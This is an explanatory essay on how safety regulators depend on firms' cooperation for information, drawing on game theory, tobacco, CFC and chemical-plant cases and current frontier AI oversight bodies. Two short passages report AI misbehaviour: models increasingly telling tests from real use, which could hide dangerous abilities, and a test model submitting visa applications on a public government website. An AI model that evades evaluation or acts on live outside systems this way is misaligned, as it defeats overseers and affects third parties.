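# How loss of cooperation between regulators and the firms they oversee affects safety oversight

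## What regulators learn from firms, and what losing cooperation means

A safety regulator is a public body that sets and enforces rules for activities that can kill people or do widespread damage when they go wrong, such as flying airliners, running nuclear reactors or drilling for oil at sea. Much of what it knows about those dangers comes from the firms it oversees. The law compels firms to provide some of this information. A firm cooperates when it chooses to give its regulator accurate information and access beyond what the regulator could compel. If the firm stops cooperating, the regulator keeps its legal powers but has less information to guide how it uses them.

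Regulators have long faced this problem in aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil. They now also face it with driverless cars and frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Good relations do not solve it, because a regulator on friendly terms with an industry can come to serve that industry instead of the public, a problem scholars call regulatory capture.

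### Why the firm knows more than its regulator

A pipeline company knows where its pipes run, how old the welds are, what the last inspection tool recorded and which alarms its operators have learned to ignore. Its regulator knows only what the company has filed and what a few inspectors have seen. This gap, which economists call information asymmetry, is wide in hazardous industries, partly because no two sites are alike.

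*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a Transportation Research Board report by a committee of 14 specialists, examines how four countries regulate pipelines and offshore oil. The US pipeline regulator sponsored the study because pipelines differ so much in design, operation and surroundings that it could not hope to identify every source of risk. Writing rules case by case would be extraordinarily expensive, even if it were possible.

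A regulator can reasonably get round this by judging firms on results when accidents are frequent enough to count, as car crashes are. For rare disasters, however, the committee found that changes in risk seldom show up in accident data. A regulator can wrongly conclude from a long period without accidents that its rules work, or from a single catastrophe that a sound system is broken.

US offshore drilling went wrong in the first way. Many observers thought the rules were working well, and in early 2010 President Obama said that new technology had made drilling significantly safer. Weeks later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. The rules had targeted known risks one at a time while rigs grew more varied and complex. Anyone could have seen that weakness beforehand by examining the rules, but it had not yet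 shown up in the accident figures.

Near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not, are the obvious substitute for accident data because they are far more common. The sociologist Charles Perrow, on whose work the committee drew, argued that small failures happen constantly in complex plants and that staff and safety devices cope with nearly all of them. In his account, disaster comes when two or more failures coincide in a way nobody planned for. If Perrow is right, much of the evidence about the next disaster is in the logs of days without an accident, and those logs belong to the firm. The committee advised regulators to work with industry to collect and analyse data on near misses, but cautioned that the data may correlate too weakly with major accidents to support enforceable limits.

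Frontier AI has near misses too. In August 2026, a test model belonging to the developer Anthropic submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, after submitting one in May. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not harmed. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, Anthropic informed the department of the submissions. The department had received all 20 applications, but the record of what had filled them in was at Anthropic.

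### The channels

Required reports are the regulator's most regular source of information from firms. The law lists the kinds of event a firm must report and sets a deadline, so the regulator gets figures it can compare across firms. The reports leave out anything the law's drafters did not foresee, and the firm is the first to decide whether an event fits the definition.

Inspections let a regulator's staff see conditions for themselves. They work best on things that change little between visits, such as a valve or a training record, and they cover only a sample of a firm's work, since an inspector sees one shift out of hundreds. Where a product is on open sale, a regulator can test it directly. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the example of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and shares the results with the public.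 Outsiders can't do that with an AI model that exists only on its developer's computers. Pre-release testing, in which a government body or outside group examines a model before the public can use it, therefore requires the developer to provide access, voluntarily or under legal compulsion.

How much access a firm gives also matters. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way. Finding it takes the full record of the agent's steps. Even full access has limits. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

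Through voluntary reports, regulators learn about events that no rule requires anyone to report, such as a pilot misreading a chart or a technician nearly opening the wrong valve. These reports can explain why an error happened, which required forms often do not, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. A rise in reports can mean more errors or more trust, and the regulator cannot tell which from the count alone.

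Confidential submissions are information that a firm gives a regulator on the understanding that the regulator will not make it public. They can contain design details and security flaws that no company would show its competitors. But outsiders cannot check what the regulator concludes from them.

Under delegated certification, the regulator lets some of the firm's employees carry out official safety checks. They know the design better than any outside inspector could, and they see it early. But they are paid by the company they are checking, so a problem that embarrasses the company may never reach the regulator.

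Regulators also learn from informal talk, such as phone calls and conversations after meetings. This is how they hear that engineers are worried about something before there is anything to report. Such talk leaves little record, and a regulator can't legally compel people to be frank as it can compel a firm to file a required report or admit an inspector.

### Rules that rest on the firm's own account

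How much a regulator needs to know depends on the kind of rule it enforces. The Transportation Research Board committee classified rules by whether they prescribe means (do this) or ends (achieve this), and whether they address one particular cause of harm (micro) or the risk of catastrophe as a whole (macro). Each of the four resulting types puts a different demand on the regulator.

| Type | Common label | Example | What the regulator has to find out |
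|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Prescriptive | Fit a scrubber to a power plant | Whether the scrubber is there and running |
| Micro-ends | Performance-based | Keep sulphur emissions below a set level | What the plant emits |
| Macro-means | Management-based | Run a system for finding and controlling the site's risks | Whether the firm's own analysis is sound and the firm acts on it |
| Macro-ends | General duty or liability | Answer for a serious accident | What happened and who was responsible |

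Regulators of hazardous industries have been adding macro-means rules for decades. After Deepwater Horizon, the US government required every offshore operator to identify and assess all the risks its operations create and to write a plan for managing them. Regulators often call such rules "performance-based", which the committee thought misleading because the rules require a firm to have a system for managing risk but seldom require any particular safety result. An inspector can measure whether a pipe wall is thick enough, but has to judge whether a company has thought hard enough about everything that could go wrong on its rig, starting from the company's own description of the rig. The committee acknowledged that enforcing such general standards can require trust in the operator's ability and willingness to comply.

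Oversight of French chemical plants and similar sites has changed in the same way. Le Coze and Journé, in *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors*, describe a system that began with fixed technical checks, such as measuring the thickness of vessels, and came to rely mainly on the safety case. In this document, a company shows how it prevents and reduces the risks of its processes. Consultants hired by the company usually write it, and state inspectors then examine and criticise it. Inspectors who have doubts can demand a review by another expert, but the company selects and contracts that expert too. However, the state gets some knowledge from outside the plant through Ineris, a national institute whose specialists help train the inspectors.

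The case for relying on firms this much is that prescriptive rules fall behind the technology and can cover only hazards the regulator already knows about. But an incomplete safety case looks much like a complete one to a reader who has never seen the plant, so it is reasonable to expect lost cooperation to do more harm under macro-means rules than under prescriptive ones. This is an inference from how the rules work, and the committee found little systematic research on how well any type performs. It also warned that management rules will fall short where the regulator cannot audit them or firms lack the skill to carry them out.

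AI developers have begun to write similar documents. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary, so in most places no inspector is responsible for scrutinizing the documents.

### How cooperation ends

Cooperation is different from compliance. A firm can comply without cooperating by obeying every rule and answering only the questions it must. An airline that breaks a rule but reports itself the same afternoon is cooperating, even though it did not comply. What counts as cooperation also depends on the law. Once a legislature makes a report compulsory, sending it is compliance, and only what the firm adds beyond the requirement is cooperation.

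A firm can withdraw cooperation by degrees. In the mildest form, it answers truthfully but narrowly, and the engineer who used to suggest that the inspector also look at the pump no longer does. Delay is a little worse, because information that arrives after a decision cannot inform it. Next, the firm stops making voluntary reports and returning calls. It may then refuse access, by turning the inspector away or declining to hand over a model, or go to court to contest the regulator's right to ask, which may tie up the information for as long as the case lasts. Falsification is more serious still, because the firm replaces true records with false ones. In the most extreme form, the firm leaves the regulator's reach altogether, for example by moving its tests to a state that requires no permit, and the regulator loses its legal powers over the activity as well as the firm's goodwill.

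This ordering is rough, and much depends on whether the regulator notices the loss of cooperation. When a firm refuses to provide information, the regulator knows what it is missing and, if it has the power, can withhold approval until it gets it. A narrow answer or a forged test result leaves the regulator thinking that it knows enough. One narrow answer about a crucial fact could easily do more damage than years of open litigation about something else.

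### Who oversees frontier AI, and what they can compel

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute routinely tests advanced models before release, with firms taking part voluntarily, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* notes. It cannot compel firms to do anything.

Its US counterpart, a unit of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and in November the Associated Press found that it had no permanent leader. Developers have nonetheless given it extensive access. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements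 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. All five major US developers had signed agreements by then. The agreements are voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that the centre lacked permanent legal standing.

An executive order of June 2026 did not change this. It created a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the text rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. In October a White House task force declared that reporting AI incidents was a national security duty and no longer voluntary,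 but UA.News found no details on how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report.

The other two bodies operate under laws that bind developers. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents (Geo News, *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models*, 2026). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees those duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer. In California, a state law has required frontier developers to report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. The Office mainly receives these reports, while the state's attorney general goes to court for penalties.

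The British institute's position also shows that a regulator can lose access without the firm deciding to stop cooperating. Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026, and for the first time the institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models. Politico reported that the White House had asked the companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

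Whether a firm refuses access or Washington blocks it, the testers in London do not see the model in time. But a firm's refusal is evidence about the firm, and the British government can respond by trying to persuade it or by legislating. If Washington is the obstacle, persuading Anthropic achieves little, and the lack of access is no sign that Anthropic has something to hide. The September case is hard to classify. The White House made a request, which a company can in principle decline, but the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models in June, so Anthropic might not have felt free to refuse. Mint treats the absence of Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic following the White House's request, while British officials spoke at the time of a protectionist shift among US companies. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations.

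## Why firms keep safety information to themselves

When a firm tells its regulator about a hazard, the regulator can use the information to write a stricter rule, which will usually bind the firm's competitors as well. Each firm therefore has a stake in what the others tell the regulator. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) analyses the resulting silence as a game between firms that the regulator tries to disrupt.

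### The information game

In the simplest version, two firms hold the same unwelcome information and each decides whether to reveal it. The table gives firm A's payoff first and firm B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B stays silent | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A reveals | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

If B stays silent, A gets 10 by staying silent too and 8 by revealing. If B reveals, A gets 6 by revealing and nothing by staying silent. A could end up with nothing because B has already shaped the new rule and A looks as if it has something to hide. Each firm therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Both can see that they do best when neither talks, so Coglianese and colleagues expect silence to hold. The firms don't need a secret pact, because each only has to understand the other's position.

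To stay silent, the firms do need confidence in each other. Coglianese and colleagues do not calculate how much, but it follows from their payoffs. Suppose A thinks B will reveal with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is then 10(1 − *p*) from silence and 8(1 − *p*) + 6*p*, or 8 − 2*p*, from revealing. Silence is better only if *p* is below one quarter. A firm that sees a 30% chance of its rival revealing should therefore reveal too, even if the rival never intended to.

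The condition is harder to meet when there are more firms. If a single disclosure does all the damage and a firm has ten rivals who decide independently, it should stay silent only while it thinks each rival's chance of disclosing is below about 3%. Firms also can't easily reassure each other that they will stay silent. *Collective Silence and Individual Voice* (Parson, Zeckhauser and Coglianese, 2002), an earlier treatment of the same problem, points out that discussing what everyone is hiding can itself give some of it away.

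In the second version of the game, the two firms no longer have the same payoffs. B gets 11 instead of 8 for revealing alone, and A gets 4 instead of 6 if both reveal. B is now better off revealing, whether or not A does. If A stays silent, B gets 11 by revealing and 10 by staying silent. If A reveals, B gets 6 by revealing and nothing by staying silent. A can work this out, so it reveals too, since 4 is better than nothing. A ends up with 4 and B with 6, although each would have got 10 if both had stayed silent.

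The 11 is realistic because the same rule can cost firms very different amounts. A rule that adds $10 to the cost of each of a firm's products can still benefit that firm if it adds $20 to the cost of each competing product, provided customers keep buying. A may talk even if B has no such advantage, because A only has to suspect that B might have one.

### How an industry keeps its members quiet

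Industries discourage firms from talking to regulators by punishing those that do. Coglianese and colleagues list angry phone calls, withdrawn invitations, expulsion from the trade association and leaks of damaging information about the firm that talked. A former vice president of a large retail company told them that competitors sometimes tried to delay the company's new construction projects after it cooperated with regulators. In the first game, if rivals can cut the payoff for talking alone from 8 to 4, a firm will stay silent unless it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to talk.

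An industry can also pay a wavering member to stay. Parson and colleagues argue that this works only when few members are wavering, because if many are, they will all demand the same payment.

The US tobacco industry may have tried both. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major cigarette companies had publicly denied the hazards of smoking for decades while recognising them internally. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* records that an appeal court upheld the findings in part. Cancer Research UK's *Big tobacco firms guilty of racketeering rules US court* (2006) reports that the trial revealed a "gentleman's agreement" between the companies not to harm each other's brands.

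Liggett, the smallest and financially weakest firm, had the least to lose by talking. According to testimony reported by the Los Angeles Times (1997), Philip Morris, the industry leader, began paying Liggett's legal fees under an agreement reached in December 1995, when those fees were running at about $10 million. The arrangement is consistent with Philip Morris buying Liggett's silence but does not prove it.

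The evidence of threats is also uncertain. Liggett spent years developing a cigarette with a palladium catalyst, meant to destroy harmful substances in the smoke, but never sold it. SourceWatch's *Project XA* cites the US government's allegation that another company, Brown & Williamson, threatened Liggett's "very existence" if it sold the cigarette. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that cigarette makers hotly denied colluding against safer products. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported Kessler's finding that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes.

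Even without threats, Liggett had a reason to hold back, because selling a "safer" cigarette would have come close to admitting that its ordinary ones were dangerous. Parson and colleagues describe the same reasoning among makers of hair spray containing vinyl chloride, a toxic gas. The available alternatives were known to cost more, so regulators and litigants would guess that a firm switching to them had discovered a health risk. The makers decided not to switch, and their silence left the regulator uninformed and kept the hazard on sale.

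Liggett broke with the industry in 1997, when it agreed with state attorneys general to release long-secret studies of how harmful and addictive cigarettes are. It then asked for special treatment in negotiations over an industry-wide settlement, but the other companies united against it and it failed to win an exemption. It received a clearer reward nine years later, when Kessler exempted it from the penalties she imposed on the others. According to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*, she did so because Liggett had left the conspiracy, had helped officials investigate, and held only 2.4% of the market.

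### How regulators break the silence

Coglianese and colleagues advise a regulator to look first for the firm that a new rule would hurt least. Their main example is the 1970s dispute over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), spray-can propellants that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. Aerosol companies were publicly united against a ban. On 17 June 1975 SC Johnson, the fifth-largest US aerosol maker, announced that it had removed CFCs from its production lines, which showed the government that a ban was feasible.

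SC Johnson could afford to give up CFCs more easily than most firms. It had developed water-based propellants 20 years earlier, and Parson and colleagues found that it used CFCs in only two of its dozens of aerosol products. They put the cost to the company at nearly nothing, which is probably too low. *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, SC Johnson's own flattering account, describes leaving the aerosol business in several countries and giving up a market-leading antiperspirant in Britain. It also says that a rival chief executive stood up in a meeting and yelled that Sam Johnson, who ran SC Johnson, was going to "ruin" the industry. The cheaper propellants that replaced CFCs later saved SC Johnson millions of dollars.

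The announcement alone did not bring a ban. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the dispute, a government task force deferred its decision that same month until the National Academy of Sciences had reported. Two federal agencies proposed a phase-out in October 1976, a month after the academy confirmed the science. SC Johnson had shown that companies could manage without CFCs, but regulators still needed independent scientists to tell them whether the gases were dangerous.

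When no firm would gain by sharing safety information, a regulator can try to reward firms that do. Suppose that while firm A stays silent, firm B would get 10 for staying silent too and 9 for talking. A reward worth 2 raises B's payoff for talking to 11, and B should then talk whatever A does. The reward can be a rule written around equipment the firm already uses, or something as small as a returned phone call. The regulator has to limit these rewards, because if it exempted every firm that talked from a rule, all of them could avoid the rule by talking.

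A regulator can also make clear that it will issue a rule whether or not firms share what they know. Withholding information then no longer protects the industry from regulation, and a firm may prefer to supply facts that make the rule cheaper to follow. If the regulator is bluffing, a firm that realizes this can wait. When the commitment is real, the effect can be large. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of CFCs and set up a panel to work out how. Firms that now had to find substitutes pooled their expertise there, and the search produced methods that cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by more than 95%.

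People inside a firm may also want to talk when the firm does not. David Kessler, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1990s, wanted to show that cigarette makers controlled the nicotine in their products. The agency's laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and learned nothing useful. Industry insiders helped far more. One confirmed that the technology existed to make tobacco without nicotine. Most informants needed little more than a promise of confidentiality and an appeal to civic duty. Investigators also found patent applications in which companies boasted about controlling nicotine, written for a different agency with no thought of the FDA. The effort to regulate tobacco still failed, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the law gave the FDA no authority over it.

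### Why compulsion is a poor substitute

US courts have given agencies wide latitude to order firms to hand over what they know, and have even upheld demands for "all documents" on a subject. But an agency can only use powers that the legislature has given it, and the FDA had no general power to subpoena tobacco companies. A firm determined to resist a subpoena can challenge it through several stages of administrative and court review.

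A bigger difficulty is that the regulator has to know what to ask for, because firms seldom volunteer more than a subpoena demands. Stephen Breyer, who wrote about regulation before he joined the Supreme Court, observed that an industry answers more narrowly when a regulator questions it more adversarially. A cooperative source will explain the background and answer follow-up questions.

Regulators also find it hard to tell when a firm's answer is incomplete. US law requires chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the studies they have done on toxic substances, and courts could fine them up to $25,000 a day for each violation. When the EPA offered an amnesty, companies produced 11,000 studies they had not disclosed before. Some companies blamed unclear rules and denied hiding anything. Either way, the EPA could hardly have demanded specific studies that only the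 companies knew existed.

Even the power to refuse approval until a firm provides its data has limits, because the regulator may not know that data is missing. The drug company Eli Lilly applied to sell a medicine called Oraflex in the United States without disclosing deaths among patients overseas. The FDA could have kept Oraflex off the market, but it didn't know about those deaths. The drug reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the US before the company had to withdraw it.

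Compulsion can reach firms that would never volunteer information, and it works best when the regulator already has a lead. In 2003, for example, after an insider told New York's attorney general about improper trading in mutual funds, US financial regulators knew which records to order the funds to produce. Coglianese and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators try informal contact first unless the problem is urgent or a willing source seems unlikely, partly because an adversarial relationship is hard to repair.

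### Choosing not to know

A firm can also avoid having anything to reveal by not investigating hazards, a choice often called strategic ignorance. It has a reason to do this if learning about a hazard would bring pressure to make expensive changes. The law can strengthen this reason. A court may hold a firm liable for harm done while it knew of a risk and failed to act, and a duty to hand over completed studies requires nothing of a firm that has not done any.

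Tobacco companies reportedly tried to stay ignorant by agreeing not to do in-house biological research on the cigarettes they sold (SourceWatch, *Gentleman's Agreement*). The agreement seems to have weakened for the reason one would expect from the information game. In a 1968 memo, quoted in SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development*, Philip Morris's research director suspected that rivals were increasing such research "in spite of previous arrangements", and argued that the company needed its own data. But he wanted the data to counter public health studies, so a broken agreement would not necessarily have helped a regulator.

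Strategic ignorance, in which a firm deliberately avoids studying a risk, is harder for a regulator to deal with than silence, because rewards, threats and subpoenas can only bring out studies that have already been done.

### One plant and its inspector

Coglianese and colleagues treat disclosure as all or nothing. They acknowledge that real firms release facts selectively and spin them, but argue that the basic problem is still getting a firm to say something accurate against its own interest. Selective disclosure does make a firm's information less valuable, because the firm can reveal what would burden its competitors and hide what would burden itself, leaving the regulator with a slanted picture. When the FDA became interested in tobacco, the chief executive of Philip Morris agreed to show agency officials around a factory, the first that anyone on their team had seen. Coglianese and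 colleagues suspect he was trying to head off regulation.

The model also concerns rulemaking, where one firm's disclosure affects a whole industry. In daily supervision, by contrast, competitors may never hear that a plant told its inspector about a failed valve, so the plant mostly considers what the inspector will do next.

*Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010) studies one such decision at a French chemical plant owned by an American group. The stirrer in a reaction vessel failed twice, once after a power cut and once because of a software fault, and each time the reaction ran out of control. Safety equipment caught everything but a little gas. French law required the plant to report both incidents, with a minimum fine of €1,500 for failing to. Managers recorded them internally, told the parent company and asked outside researchers for a technical fix,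 but did not tell the inspectorate.

The plant had excellent relations with its inspectors. It had gone 15 years without a formal notice, and both sides described their dealings as transparent. Managers readily admitted minor problems, such as changes made without a permit. Etienne suggests that these admissions built a reputation for openness, and that reporting a serious near miss would have put that reputation at risk. If that is right, a steady flow of minor reports is weak evidence that a firm is not hiding something worse.

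Fear of a penalty for not reporting seems to have played almost no part. The group's standards required managers to report incidents internally but not to the state, and its auditors checked those standards every three months. The plant tended to follow state rules closely only where the group's standards covered the same issues. The safety manager also cited a sister plant where an inspector had halted production after a report, but that happened after the two incidents, so it can't explain the original decision. Etienne reconstructed this months later and at a single plant, so the study suggests possible motives but doesn't show how common they are.

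His survey, which is broader but less detailed, went to the 240 French chemical plants in the highest hazard category, and about a third replied. Asked what they would do after an incident, 7.9% said they would report it immediately and 5.3% said they would not report it. The other 86.8% would first assess it internally and then decide whether to report it. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because the official definition of an incident depends on whether its consequences were "significant", which someone has to judge.

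Etienne also looked at the 135 chemical industry events in the French national database for 2006 and found that outsiders could very likely have noticed 108 of them, for example because of a fire, an explosion or dead fish in a river. Visible events may be the more serious ones, but the figures are also what one would expect if plants mainly report what they cannot hide. One survey respondent, whose main concern in dealing with the regulator was the cost of a halt in production, wrote on the questionnaire that he would "never again" report an incident.

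## How enforcement builds or destroys trust

Firms decide what to tell a regulator partly based on how it treated them last time. If it fined them for a problem they admitted, they have a reason to hide the next one. If it overlooks every problem, they can neglect safety and stay on friendly terms with it. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, used game theory to work out when a regulator can avoid both outcomes.

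### A game between one firm and one agency

In each round of Scholz's game, a firm either complies in good faith or evades the rules, and an agency either enforces flexibly or insists on the letter of the law. Flexible enforcement means overlooking trivial violations and accepting a cheaper method if it achieves the rule's purpose. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the firm's payoff first and the agency's second, using illustrative numbers.

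| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm does better by evading. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the agency is flexible, and 1 instead of 0 if the agency is strict. The agency reasons the same way and enforces strictly. Each ends up with 1, though both would have got 3 by cooperating. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It differs from the information game between rival firms, in which each wanted to do whatever the other did, because here each side does best by exploiting a partner who trusts it.

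The agency's temptation is less obvious than the firm's. Scholz illustrates it with two pollution cases he investigated in California. In one, a firm changed its production process, which cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have and cost considerably less. The agency could have accepted the change and then demanded the scrubber as well, cutting pollution further at the firm's expense. The firm could have exaggerated what its new process achieved. Because both were wary, the firm sent formal letters about its progress, and the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone. In the other case, a long legal battle between the two sides delayed the firm's modernisation for several years, and the firm finally installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency.

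Scholz uses "cooperation" to mean that a firm complies more fully than strict enforcement alone would make it. This differs from sharing information, but the two are linked. He expects firms to be more willing to report new problems that no rule covers if the agency is likely to help solve them rather than write a simple rule and enforce it to the letter.

Most firms and regulators deal with each other repeatedly, so a regulator can offer future flexibility in return for compliance. Under tit-for-tat enforcement, the regulator starts out flexible, turns strict in the round after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. Whether this keeps the firm honest depends on the weight, *w*, that the firm gives the next round. This weight ranges from 0, if the next round doesn't matter to the firm at all, to 1, if it matters as much as the current one.

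Over two rounds, a firm that always complies gets 3 + 3*w*. A firm that evades in one round and complies in the next gets 5 and then 0, because the agency turns strict in the round when the firm complies. Always complying is better if 3 + 3*w* is more than 5, so *w* has to be above two thirds. A firm that evades in every round gets 5 once and 1 each time after that, and always complying is better than this if *w* is above one half. Occasional evasion is harder to deter than constant evasion because an agency playing tit-for-tat forgives so quickly. Scholz draws on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's result that if neither of these evasion strategies does better than always complying, no other strategy does either.

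The agency has the same payoffs in this example, so it too must give the next round a weight of at least two thirds. Otherwise it gains by accepting the new process and then demanding the scrubber.

Forgiveness is still useful because it gives a firm that the agency has caught a reason to reform. The firm must comply through one strict round, earning 0, before the agency relents, but it does better this way than by evading forever if *w* is above one third. A permanent blacklist would deter occasional cheating more strongly, but firms on the list would have no reason to start complying.

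### What shortens the horizon

Scholz put the cost of capital for an average industrial company at up to 20% a year. If rounds last a year and the firm is sure to face the agency again, that gives a *w* of about 0.8, a little above two thirds. If the firm sees a one-in-five chance that the relationship will end, *w* falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the firm does better by cheating every other year. *w* also falls to 0.64 if the agency takes two years instead of one to find out what the firm did.

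Infrequent contact with firms is a serious problem for some agencies. According to figures Scholz cites, the US workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while the food processing division of the Food and Drug Administration had one for every 77. The food inspectors had the more cooperative reputation.

A firm close to bankruptcy cares little about next year's inspections. An upcoming election can also weaken cooperation if firms expect it to bring a change that makes cooperation unrewarding. Staff turnover could do similar damage if only the departing inspector remembers that the firm was candid. The same logic applies to a race to market, although this is not one of Scholz's examples. A company that expects to win or lose its market within months has little reason to worry about how a regulator will treat it in two years.

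After a well-publicised catastrophe, the public may push an agency to crack down on every firm, including those with good records. But if leniency brings the agency enough political support, it will be lenient whatever the firm does, and the firm will do best by evading every time. Scholz calls this the enforcement equivalent of capture.

He also calculates how a regulator can make cooperation easier to sustain. One example uses different payoffs but starts from the same threshold of two thirds. If the agency lets cooperative firms meet its goals 10% more cheaply, the threshold falls to 0.23. If it gets better at monitoring firms that already comply, the threshold rises to 0.92, because part of the reward for complying is freedom from close supervision. In this model, the threshold depends on how much better the agency treats a cooperative firm than an evasive one, so raising the penalty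 equally for everyone doesn't change it.

The model assumes that the agency knows by the end of each round what the firm has done. That is reasonable for a violation that inspectors can see, such as a missing scrubber. But an agency can't retaliate against a firm for concealing a near miss if the agency never finds out, so tit-for-tat is probably better at getting firms to follow rules that inspectors can check than at getting them to report problems openly.

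### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) turned tit-for-tat into advice for regulators. In its enforcement pyramid, an inspector starts with persuasion and, if the firm does not respond, moves up through warnings and fines to prosecution and finally revoking the firm's licence. The inspector moves back down once the firm puts things right. The pyramid narrows towards the top because inspectors should settle most cases at the bottom and rarely reach the top.

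They proposed a second pyramid for types of regulation, which runs from letting an industry regulate itself to detailed government rules. In between, each firm writes its own rules, and the government approves them and steps in if the firm fails to enforce them.

Scholz assumes that firms want only to minimise their costs. John Braithwaite, a criminologist who had interviewed managers at drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, thought this was only partly true. Even where the authorities never prosecuted, profit-making nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements. Some managers said they agreed because it was the law, others because the inspector had persuaded them that residents would benefit. Managers like these can take a threat as an insult. One nursing home administrator complained about inspectors from a punitive agency: "They treat you as if you are doing something wrong."

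But if a regulator only ever persuades, firms that care only about cost will take advantage. Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. These numbers are one official's impression, but if firms vary roughly this much, inspectors need an approach that works even when they don't know which kind of firm they are dealing with. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that tit-for-tat does, because it leaves conscientious managers alone and penalizes the rest if they cheat.

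They allow for exceptions. Inspectors told Braithwaite of nursing home owners who resented government orders so much that they let the authorities close the homes. Fines do not work on such people, so the regulator needs the power to stop them operating. Persuasion also fails with a firm motivated only by profit that the regulator will never deal with again, such as a foreign company that commits a single customs offence.

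A severe threat may deter little if the firm doubts the regulator will carry it out. Suppose a regulator's only sanction is to revoke a licence, which would cost the firm $100 million. Few regulators would close a plant over a missing maintenance record, and the firm knows it. If the firm puts the chance of revocation at one in a thousand, the expected cost is $100,000. A $500,000 fine that the regulator would impose half the time has an expected cost of $250,000. A ladder of sanctions gives the regulator a believable threat at each stage. It also makes the most severe sanction more believable, since a court or a minister will more readily accept the closure of a plant that has already ignored a warning and a fine.

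Ayres and Braithwaite still want a severe sanction at the top, and argue that the more severe it is, the less often the agency will need tough enforcement. Starting with persuasion also takes few resources. They point out that a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines.

Escalating enforcement step by step takes time, which a regulator may not have if a pressure vessel is about to burst. Feldman (2025), in *Regulatory Design, Trust, and Voluntary Compliance*, suggests that sanctions may be safest where an activity could cause serious and immediate harm. He advises against relying on deterrence where a regulator needs people to do more than the rules require. Safety regulators often face both situations at once, because the hazard is urgent and the people who understand it work for the firm. One option is to handle the two separately, by ordering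 the plant to shut down at once but treating the manager who reported the fault leniently.

### When it pays a firm to report itself

According to Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), a regulator can get violators to report themselves by setting the penalty for reporting no higher than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If a firm has a 10% chance of being found out and would then pay a $1 million fine, staying silent costs it $100,000 on average, so it should report if doing so costs less than that. A firm that dislikes risk would pay somewhat more to avoid the uncertainty.

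The regulator gains because it does not have to search for violators who come forward. If it sets the penalty for self-reported violations just below $100,000, breaking the rules remains about as expensive as before, so deterrence hardly changes. If it waives the penalty, a firm can break a rule for profit, report itself and pay nothing. Full amnesty therefore suits honest mistakes better than deliberate violations, unless the regulator also takes away whatever the firm gained.

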